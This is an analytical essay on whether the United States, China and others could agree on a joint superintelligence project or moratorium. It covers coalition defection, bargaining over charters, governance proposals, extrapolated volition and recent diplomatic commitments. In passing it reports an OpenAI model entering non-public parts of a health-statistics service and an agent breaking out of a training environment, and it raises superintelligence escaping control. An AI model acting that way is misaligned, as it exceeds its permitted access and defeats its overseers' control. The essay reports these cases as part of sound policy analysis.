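The last row is the most realistic for a coalition led by the United States and China, since neither can coerce the other as it can coerce smaller countries. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the two leaders, with a 19% chance that at least one of them defects. Their influence can also work against the coalition, because if one leader left, other countries might decide that the ban had failed and leave too.

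Bostrom and colleagues suggest that parties could share their evidence, treat being the only optimist as a sign that they are wrong, or accept a majority vote. In their five-party example, a majority vote does almost as well as perfect knowledge of the initiative's value. These remedies work for parties that disagree honestly about what is good for the world, but they won't restrain a government that wants to dominate its rivals, or one that votes but intends to ignore the result.

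### Who is capable today

Nobody knows what it would take to build superintelligence, so the best available guide to how many parties would have to agree is the number of developers at or near the frontier of current AI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the US frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also lists Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among the largest frontier developers by computing power.

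China has many more developers, though they are somewhat behind. Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Some of the developers were unexpected. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, and the food-delivery company Meituan joined only in June 2026, with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The gap depends on the test. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the leading American models at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But British and American government testers found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at cyberattacks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi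 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Some of this capability depends on the American companies. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, although analysts quoted in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) think the gap has also narrowed for other reasons. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so they might take longer than seven months to overtake the American companies.

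Far fewer companies make advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's AI chips, and it relies on a Dutch company, ASML, for its most advanced lithography machines. With the help of these companies and their governments, a coalition could cut off the supply of AI chips to a country that refused to join. This would work less well against China than against most other countries, because China makes its own AI chips.

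Taiwan's membership would be awkward because China claims the island as its own territory. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's relationship to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

New developers could also appear, because much of the world's computing power is outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) had 20% to 30% of it at the end of 2025, and that the AI laboratories of Google and Meta had about another 15%. Much of the rest runs cloud services and systems that recommend videos or products, and its owners could use some of it to develop advanced AI instead.

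The number of parties depends on whether companies or governments have to sign. There are dozens of capable companies, but nearly all of them answer to the US or Chinese government. If both governments can control their own companies, a joint project needs the consent of those two states and the help of a few more that host the chip industry. But they may not have that control, and a government could secretly help a company it claimed to have stopped.

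### Could a few leaders simply agree?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that coordination is as hard as people suppose (*An easy coordination problem?*, 2026). Grace observes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge danger, yet are racing to build it. Grace asks whether the four, if they decided together to pause, would really be unable to win over the other people they needed or work out how to enforce the deal. China's leader would also have to agree, but Grace sees no obvious reason that he would refuse to talk or be impossible to persuade. Grace adds that the four are rich, powerful and clever, and that one was on a world champion team at the board game Diplomacy.

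Some of what the leaders say supports Grace's argument. Scher and colleagues cite Musk's suggestion that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. If the other three have the same motive, a pact that stopped all four would remove much of their reason to race.

However, company leaders have less freedom than Grace's questions imply. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit their output, so a private agreement might be illegal. The government could exempt it or order a halt itself, but then the four would need the government's agreement as well as each other's.

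AI companies also depend on outside investors. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Investors who finance spending on that scale expect growth, and may replace a chief executive who stops pursuing it.

Staff can continue their work elsewhere if their company stops. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within days. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to start a rival. A pact between four companies would therefore have to cover any company their staff might join or start, as well as Meta and the developers in China.

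Governments may not want the race to end. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes the United States and China as locked in a contest that will shape the global balance of power for decades. A government that believes this could fund another laboratory if the existing ones paused.

These objections show that four executives could not stop the race by themselves, but a joint request from all four would make it much easier for a government to act. Grace is also discussing only a pause, and a joint project would require more from the four executives.

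### Two governments and the rest of the world

MIRI's answer relies on governments. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A deal between the two would therefore provide more time, but others would eventually have to join or be stopped.

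Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while non-members would face sanctions and a ban on buying AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could act to disrupt the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call cooperation "far from unrealistic" if the leading AI nations come to understand the risks of a race.

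The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is encouraging, but an agreement on superintelligence would need a better one. The treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets the credit for keeping down the number of nuclear powers. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea signed, left and then built them. The world has survived these four failures, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside such an agreement could be as dangerous as a large thermonuclear war.

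A coalition could use the chip supply to stop most countries, but using force against some of them would be dangerous. Russia, for example, has a large nuclear arsenal, so the coalition would have to deny it chips or offer it terms it would accept. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the UN Security Council would join only if it suited their interests. Two powers could probably hold back the rest of the world for some years, which would be enough if the joint laboratory finished its work by then.

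### How the number grows

Staying at the frontier is getting more expensive. Anthropic spent only $433 million on computing in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and few companies can match what it spends now. But training a model of any fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, so the number of parties able to reach a given dangerous level of capability could keep rising even if a joint project stopped everyone else from advancing the frontier.

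Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will grow from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The number of developers will be smaller, because one developer can make many models. But if there were 50 developers, there would be a 39% chance of at least one holdout even if coalition pressure had cut each one's chance of going ahead to 1%.

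Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread capability faster still. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's overall measure. The gap is wider for cyberattacks, but the UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, found in July 2026 that it had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7. Users still need chips to train a stronger model, but a downloaded one can write code, help with experiments and produce training data.

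The decision to release a model openly is subject to the unilateralist's curse, because dozens of developers can each make it, one release is enough, and nobody can recall the copies. Government controls still have gaps. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models did not yet cover open ones.

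If the lag persisted, anyone could download a model able to automate AI research about four months after a leading company released one. This strengthens the case for halting development before anybody trains such a model, as Scher and colleagues propose. But governments may not be frightened into negotiating until such a model arrives, and by then they could have only months before an agreement between two governments was no longer enough.

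Governments could gain time without first agreeing on a joint project. They could restrict open releases of the most capable models, and companies could make their models harder to distil. According to tilmanr and Schaeffer, distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot to Chinese capabilities and is relatively easy to counter.

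## Who would run the project, and whose values it would serve

The fifth premise is that the United States and China could not agree on the same project, even if no other country had to agree. Both may prefer almost any joint project to a race, yet each will want its own people in charge, its own territory as the site and its own values in the AI. This is a distributive conflict, in which the parties all want a gain but disagree about how to divide it.

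### Wanting a deal but not the same deal

Torges illustrates the problem with a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends would rather go to a concert together than alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The table applies the game to two states that each back one of two charters for a joint project. If they back different charters, there is no project and they race. The payoffs are illustrative, and State A's is listed first in each pair.

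| | State B backs A's charter | State B backs B's charter |
|---|---|---|
| **State A backs A's charter** | 10, 6 | 1, 1 |
| **State A backs B's charter** | 1, 1 | 6, 10 |

Neither state would want to cheat once both backed the same charter, but choosing one is difficult. If they must decide at the same time, the only equilibrium that treats them alike has each insisting on its own charter 64% of the time. They agree only 46% of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 4.2, less than the 6 it would get if both backed the other's charter.

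Greater fear of failure would barely help the states agree. If failure were worth −100 to each state instead of 1, the chance of agreement in this equilibrium would rise only to 50%, because each state would also have more reason to hope that the other would back down. Deciding by coin toss would give each state 8 on average, but few governments would let a coin toss decide who controls superintelligence. If one state commits first, agreement is easy because the other does best to follow. However, both states then want to commit first, and in repeated talks either may refuse a good offer in the hope of a better one.

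Torges argues that even superintelligent negotiators could fail to agree. One charter might produce the largest total benefit and another the most equal division, and a reasonable negotiator could defend either as fair. Negotiators may also start with different beliefs about whether a threat is a bluff. They could try to agree on a standard of fairness first, but each standard favours somebody, so they would face the same problem again. A negotiator that accepted any offer would avoid deadlock but could be exploited by the others.

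People's standards of fairness differ. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Torges cites research in which average offers from Western students usually fell between 42% and 48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. These results are only weak evidence about treaties, because diplomats have months to learn what the other side will accept.

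Ignorance can make agreement easier. If neither state knew which charter would favour it, each would value both at 8 and accept either. Torges therefore thinks that today's developers could agree more easily than successors who can see further ahead, much as Bostrom thought that powers should start a joint project early. But developers who want to avoid conflict might still prefer separate, compatible systems, since two merged teams are hard to govern. Torges knows of no case in which rivals built a single system just to solve a coordination problem. The countries behind Concorde and the International Space Station mainly wanted to share costs or expertise.

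### What a charter must settle

A charter would have to specify who votes and who has a veto, where the laboratory is, who pays for it, who works there and who may use the model. It would also have to cover military use, the division of benefits and the right to shut the project down.

The most specific answers are in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty. It models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* outlines a "CERN for AI" that would pool the work of many companies and countries for civilian purposes. The table compares these plans with the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed.

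| Question | Forethought | Hausenloy and colleagues | Brundage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and vetoes | Votes follow investment; major decisions need two-thirds | No voting rules | Wider consent for weightier decisions; details open |
| Location | Half the computing power in the United States, half in other founding countries | A neutral country such as Singapore | One or more highly secure data centres |
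| Funding | Members buy shares | Member states, in unspecified amounts | Companies and governments, in stages |
| Staff | One or more AI companies under contract | Researchers who pass tests of expertise and security | Experts from companies and countries that now compete |
| Access to the model | Two-thirds of founders must agree to unlock it | Inside the laboratory only; members receive vetted results | Limited access to the strongest model, wider access to weaker ones |
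| Military use | A general aim of preventing destructive uses | No rule | Undecided |
| Benefits | Profits follow investment, with 10% of shares for countries in good standing | "Equitable" shares, with no formula | Worldwide, with commercial terms undecided |
| Right to shut down | Leaders of every founding country | Work stops if safety is unproven; no named judge | No named holder |

### Forethought's American majority

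Forethought proposes a project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no vote.

The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders, so any four allies could block the United States. But the draft treaty does not include the requirement for founders' consent. Without it, if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 shares that carry votes, just over two-thirds, and could decide everything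 by itself.

Forethought defends the imbalance as necessary to get the United States to join, and argues that allies can provide most of the benefit of an international project by influencing a few important decisions. Allies would have some leverage over the terms because several supply equipment or materials for making chips. Forethought suggests they form a bloc before approaching Washington, which would help them commit first.

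The founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population. Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, so China could only buy shares. Countries that stopped training frontier models would receive some profits, access to approved models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut off AI-related trade with countries that did not stop. China would have to give up its own programme in return for promises from a body under American control. If it refused, the plan would amount to a national project with allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar American-led partnership and leaves agreements with adversaries until the last of its five phases.

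Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, concedes in its notes that the plan underrepresents most of humanity and that the United States might not let other countries control shutdown switches. Instead, each founding member could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. The author has also become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

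A founder might also use its switch by mistake or to win concessions. If each of nine founders had a 5% chance of doing so each year, there would be a 37% chance each year that at least one did.

### Two designs that leave control open

Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and China could together champion their consortium, which every other country could join. Their plan therefore excludes fewer governments than Forethought's, but it would keep most members out of the research. Scientists would work in separate compartments and face prison for revealing secrets. The consortium would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that inclusion conflicts with security, and suggest that many countries join the ban on outside development but only a few take part in the most advanced work.

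In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil do not say who would run the laboratory. They promise "democratic oversight" and would let development proceed once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe, but they do not specify which leaders, or what happens if the leaders disagree with the experts or with one another.

Members of Brundage's project would first build secure chips and data centres, then agree on how to make stronger AI safe, develop AI well beyond human level, and finally distribute its benefits. They could join gradually so that no member had to take a large risk at once. For example, one company could contribute 1% of its computing power, a second could match it, and the first could then raise its share to 3%.

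Brundage wants "decentralized decision-making over centralized capabilities". Governments and the public would help set the AI's rules and decide how much risk to accept, such as whether to tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for the next advance. A country with a secret project could use its vote to delay the shared one, so Brundage suggests possibly letting randomly chosen people make some decisions. Brundage hopes every country will eventually join, but would begin with the United States, its close allies and the countries that supply the chip industry, and says China's role "can't be postponed for too long". Brundage admits that military use is one of the hardest questions, that the project could become an ineffective bureaucracy, and that a poor design could concentrate power dangerously.

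According to a Chatham House essay, each CERN member state has one vote on the council, which decides by simple majority, so no state can dominate. The voting rule would matter far more in a laboratory that, unlike CERN, might decide the balance of world power. The table applies three plausible rules to the whole world, using population figures and the shares of computing capacity in the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025).

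| Basis for votes | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per UN member | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Population | about 4% | about 17% |
| AI computing capacity | about 75% | 15% |

Each rule can reasonably be defended and each favours a different party, so this is the kind of dispute that Torges describes. The *Blueprint* itself recommends that countries other than the United States and China pool their resources and develop competitive models. These countries fear dependence on foreign AI, and a laboratory jointly controlled by the United States and China might not reassure them.

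Vetoes might satisfy both great powers. The 1946 plan for atomic energy failed partly because the Soviet Union objected to losing its veto. In the moratorium that Scher and colleagues drafted, each member of the executive council can veto the technical body's decisions, and a deadlock would usually leave existing restrictions in force. In a joint project, a deadlock could prevent members from halting a dangerous training run, unless the charter made stopping the default. That default would be safer, but any member with a veto could then hold up the project until it got what it wanted.

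### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

A charter would also have to specify the AI's goals. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed basing them on people's volition, meaning what they would choose if they knew the facts, without letting any group impose its own goals. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is box A and his volition is box B.

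Yudkowsky's AI would make the same kind of inference about all of humanity, predicting what people would want if they were better informed, could think faster, were closer to their own ideals and had matured further together. It would act where those predicted wishes cohered. Coherence differs from a majority vote because a strong, settled wish of 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, it would consult a programmer or shut down safely.

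This procedure would be only a starting point. The AI would first ask what kind of AI people would want, and might then replace itself with something quite different. The programmers would therefore not have to answer every moral question correctly at the start.

One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give people no motive to fight over the AI's initial design. Yudkowsky imagines unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers deciding what advice to give an atheist American Jew who is building a superintelligence. They would like to recommend the Quran but know they would be ignored, so they must look for advice that they would also be willing to follow. Yudkowsky thinks they would recommend extrapolating everyone's wishes. By the same reasoning, programmers deserve no larger vote than anybody else. Yudkowsky admits not knowing whether two equally cautious projects would still have something to fight over.

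Governments would probably reject a project based on extrapolated volition, which gives weight to people and none to states. A ruling party would have good reason to refuse if it suspected that better-informed citizens would reject its rule. Leaders also want AI to serve national aims, and those who see AI as a contest between nations would regard giving every human being equal weight as a defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg's call for actions that speed American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

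A government would also struggle to check the result. Yudkowsky warns against believing a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests, but a government would have to accept a similar claim from a machine. He considers appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome, but governments could then fight over the appointment.

The method's designers would still have to make choices, such as how far to extrapolate and whose minds to include. Some critics fear a tyranny of the extrapolated majority and would rather have the AI serve each person's wishes separately. Yudkowsky replies that this would permanently fix the programmers' rules for who counts as an individual and how individuals affect one another. He argues that a collective process could later choose to serve people individually, but a religious minority might not trust it to do so.

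Extrapolated volition is more promising as a compromise, since none of the rival states wrote it. States in conflict over who gets what need an option that stands out, and giving equal weight to all living people is an obvious candidate. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend it on these grounds in *Aligned to whom?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, without claiming that it is ideal.

### Can the question of values wait?

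Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in *Aligned to whom?* that disagreement about values is moot at present, because nobody can give an AI any particular goals. They think the debate is harmful too, because it makes superintelligence look like a prize and so encourages a race. They advise leaders to decide first whether to rush ahead, and later what to do with a safe superintelligence.

If superintelligence would kill everyone, governments with opposed values can agree to a moratorium on building it. Their disagreement over values is a bigger obstacle to a joint project, even though MIRI expects such a project to fail technically. Members would be paying for a laboratory meant to learn how to give an AI chosen goals, and they would want to know beforehand whose goals those would be.

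The premise is also less likely to hold for weaker systems. Developers can already influence how their models behave, though not reliably, so members could argue over censorship, surveillance or weapons long before the laboratory built superintelligence.

Forethought proposes postponing part of the question with an interim treaty, which members would replace within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Members could then take advice from advanced AI when negotiating the replacement. But they would also know better who stood to gain, and the countries with the most control over the AI would dominate the talks. Delay is therefore safest for the strongest member, and the others have reason to demand guarantees at the start.

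### A laboratory that becomes a government

A joint project might concentrate more power than any government has ever held. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a project whose board would decide whom or what its AGI obeyed. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board could stop rivals from building their own, automate most of the economy, raise an army and disarm other powers without bloodshed. The board could later hand power back, but nobody could force it to.

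To dominate the rest of the world, the project would need very fast, sustained progress that did not depend on outsiders. Forethought thinks the evidence cannot rule this out. A national project would pose the same danger with fewer people to object, so the fear of domination is a weak reason to prefer one. It is a stronger reason to oppose any monopoly, because banning rival projects would remove the competitors best able to resist. Rendall and colleagues add that if superintelligence escaped control, the AI itself might dominate.

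Forethought's main safeguard is to give several governments real control, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. It would also fix each country's voting weight so that no member could gain votes by rapidly creating digital citizens. Brundage proposes protecting whistleblowers, removing leaders when necessary and making public who can change the AI's goals. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a special division with plans for responding to internal power grabs. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* would instead leave development to one or more companies with shareholders around the world. That would spread the profits, but most small shareholders would have little say over the AI.

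Most of these measures work only while the members are still strong enough to enforce them. Some safeguards also conflict with each other. The secrecy that Hausenloy and colleagues want would make the model harder to steal, but would also make it harder for staff to warn the world that someone was seizing control.

Deciding which countries can join presents a similar problem. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, partly because of a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries favoured rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. But Forethought recognises that countries outside the coalition might steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack data centres to avoid living under a world government they had no part in. Admitting them would reduce that danger, but would give authoritarian states a say in what the AI was for.

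## What governments and companies have been willing to agree

The sixth premise is that political will is missing in the time available. Leaders have talked a great deal about cooperating on AI, so the best test of their will is what they have agreed to give up. From weakest to strongest, they could talk, exchange warnings about incidents, adopt common standards, limit how capable AI may become, accept a moratorium, or build superintelligence together. (A government that badly wanted a share in the result might accept the last of these before a moratorium.)

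| Commitment | Agreed by early December 2026 | Proposed only |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Bletchley Declaration (2023); US–China talks (2024 and 2026) | |
| Exchanging warnings | US–China incident channel (2026) | |
| Common standards | Human control of nuclear launches (2024); human involvement in major military action (2026); company safety thresholds (2024) | Xi Jinping's call for shared rules |
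| Limits on capability | Nothing | Altman and Brockman's shared limits |
| Moratorium | Nothing | Statement on Superintelligence; MIRI's draft agreement |
| Joint project | Nothing | Hassabis's "CERN"; the consortium of Hausenloy and colleagues |

### Talks before 2026

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to study the risks and keep meeting, but not to slow AI development or admit inspectors.

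Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments' experts should discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, but Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* blames the makeup of the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. However, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) also lists China's science and industry ministries among the participants.

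Later in 2024, Biden and Xi went a little further and agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little other cooperation followed, according to Malay Mail (2026).

### The dialogue and the warning channel

Official talks on AI between the US and China resumed under Trump in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Bessent kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Within a week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The summit between Trump and Xi produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts quoted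 in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued its working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating.

The governments left most of the channel undefined. The White House did not explain what would count as an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. It is also unclear who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article reports that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service. If a model did this to a Chinese government system, the published terms would not establish whether Washington had to warn Beijing, or how soon. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin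 of the Atomic Scientists*, fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

The next session was due in November. Bessent expected it to cover the testing of models before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither. On 17 November the governments still had not announced a date, and it is unconfirmed whether the session took place. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes exchanges on testing and serious incidents, but no commitment to slow AI development.

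### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement is broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, and is the strongest commitment the two governments have made on AI.

The understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military AI decisions is still weak. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" operations, without defining "major". A person who approves a thousand targets an hour is involved in each decision but has little control over it. Neither side has explained how the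 understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

Few leaders want a machine to start a war without them, so each country also gave up little by promising to prevent it. The understanding restricts how armies use AI but leaves both countries free to make AI as capable as they can. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same week the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

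### Why the two governments stop there

The American government objects in principle to international control of AI. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI rather than rein it in, and he rejected global control. *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also claimed a large lead over China. Days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance". A joint project would be a far more powerful form of global governance than anything Kratsios was criticising.

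In May 2026, Bessent doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected the United States to write its own practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". A lead therefore makes Washington more willing to discuss rules, because it expects to set them, even though it has less reason to pool its work.

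China has asked for more international governance than the United States will accept. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. In July 2026 Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. These proposals emphasise an equal voice for all countries and access to the technology for poorer ones. They do not include a cap on AI capabilities or a joint laboratory for superintelligence.

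Xi's support for common rules is only modest evidence of political will, because a country that is behind in AI loses less from rules that restrain the leading country, and may gain from them. The evidence would be stronger if China offered a significant concession, such as letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

Chinese specialists have gone further than their government. *China US launch AI dialogue* finds Chinese policy experts open to discussing the risks of advanced AI, and cites Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, who urged cooperation against catastrophic risks. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, suggests that cooperation start with preventing terrorists and criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is a sensible start because both Beijing and Washington want to stop such people and can do so without restraining themselves.

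### What companies have offered

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies, including one from China, promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own compliance. At a summit in India in 2026, the heads of the three leading American developers called for international oversight. Altman and Hassabis wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted red lines and some way to enforce them.

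In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Such tools would make limits possible without committing anyone to them. The number of signatories matters because companies would struggle to continue without their researchers, but signing a letter is much easier than refusing to work.

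The most ambitious offer from a company came on 30 November, when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may surpass people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

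OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so lower scores are better. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

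Unlike a fixed cap on computing power, a limit on perplexity would not weaken as training methods improved, because it applies to the finished model, however little computing power went into training it. But developers can make a model much better at solving problems without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and they can give it tools or run thousands of copies together. A company could therefore respect the limit and still build something dangerous. Inspectors would also have to find and test the model, which is much easier to hide than a data centre.

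Altman and Brockman do not specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Arms-control agreements usually succeed or fail on these points. Without these details, a company can support limits in principle and later reject every specific limit that would restrict it.

OpenAI nevertheless suspended training and tests of its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment, and said that doing so put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The company wants shared rules so that careful laboratories do not fall behind. A participant in a trust game would behave this way, but a company might also propose limits that suited its own position. No rival has to follow, and under the plan several companies would still develop AI separately. The plan could be a step towards a moratorium,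 but it falls far short of a joint project.

### What public support is for

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.

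The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, also surveyed 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured the existing pattern of fast development with little regulation.

Both the statement and the survey concern a moratorium rather than a joint project. Someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence may be appalled by the idea of building it in an international laboratory. Others might accept the laboratory once scientists thought it safe, but object to sharing control with China. The survey question grouped people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never allow superintelligence, although only the first group could eventually support a joint project. It also did not ask whether the United States should hold back if China continued, which is the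 choice politicians expect to face. An organisation that campaigns for a ban commissioned the survey, so the exact percentage deserves some caution, but wording alone would not easily explain the gap between 64% and 5%.

Public opinion can therefore help a government that wants to restrain AI, and may turn against one that seems reckless, but it is much less help to a government that wants to hand its best technology to a shared project.

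### An inspection agency instead of a joint laboratory

Some supporters of international control think campaigning for a "CERN for AI" is a mistake. The name covers very different projects. In Europe it often means a public laboratory that would reduce dependence on American companies. Such a laboratory would probably remain two or three generations behind the leaders, so it would add another developer without slowing the others. A project that merged the leading companies and stopped all other work would do more for safety, but the companies would fiercely resist it.

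These critics would rather start with red lines, a short list of things no developer may do, and then create an agency to check compliance. Governments can agree on a prohibition before they settle every technical detail. The European Union passed its AI Act first and set up an office to work out many of the thresholds afterwards. The American government already accepts the idea of a threshold at home. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 directs the National Security Agency to define a level of dangerous cyber capability and share it with developers. However, that level is classified, so other countries could not adopt it as a common threshold.

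The case for trying an agency first is persuasive. Countries would not have to merge their programmes, choose a host or decide whose values a shared superintelligence would serve. They could start with a few prohibitions and add more as they learned to verify compliance. If they later wanted a joint project, they would need inspectors anyway.

But an agency avoids only some of the obstacles. It would still have to detect secret work and deal with countries that refused to join. It would also leave rivals free to race up to each red line, and a state just below the line might need little time to cross it. A joint project offers its members a share of the benefits in return for stopping their own projects, while an agency would have to offer something else, such as access to chips or approved models.

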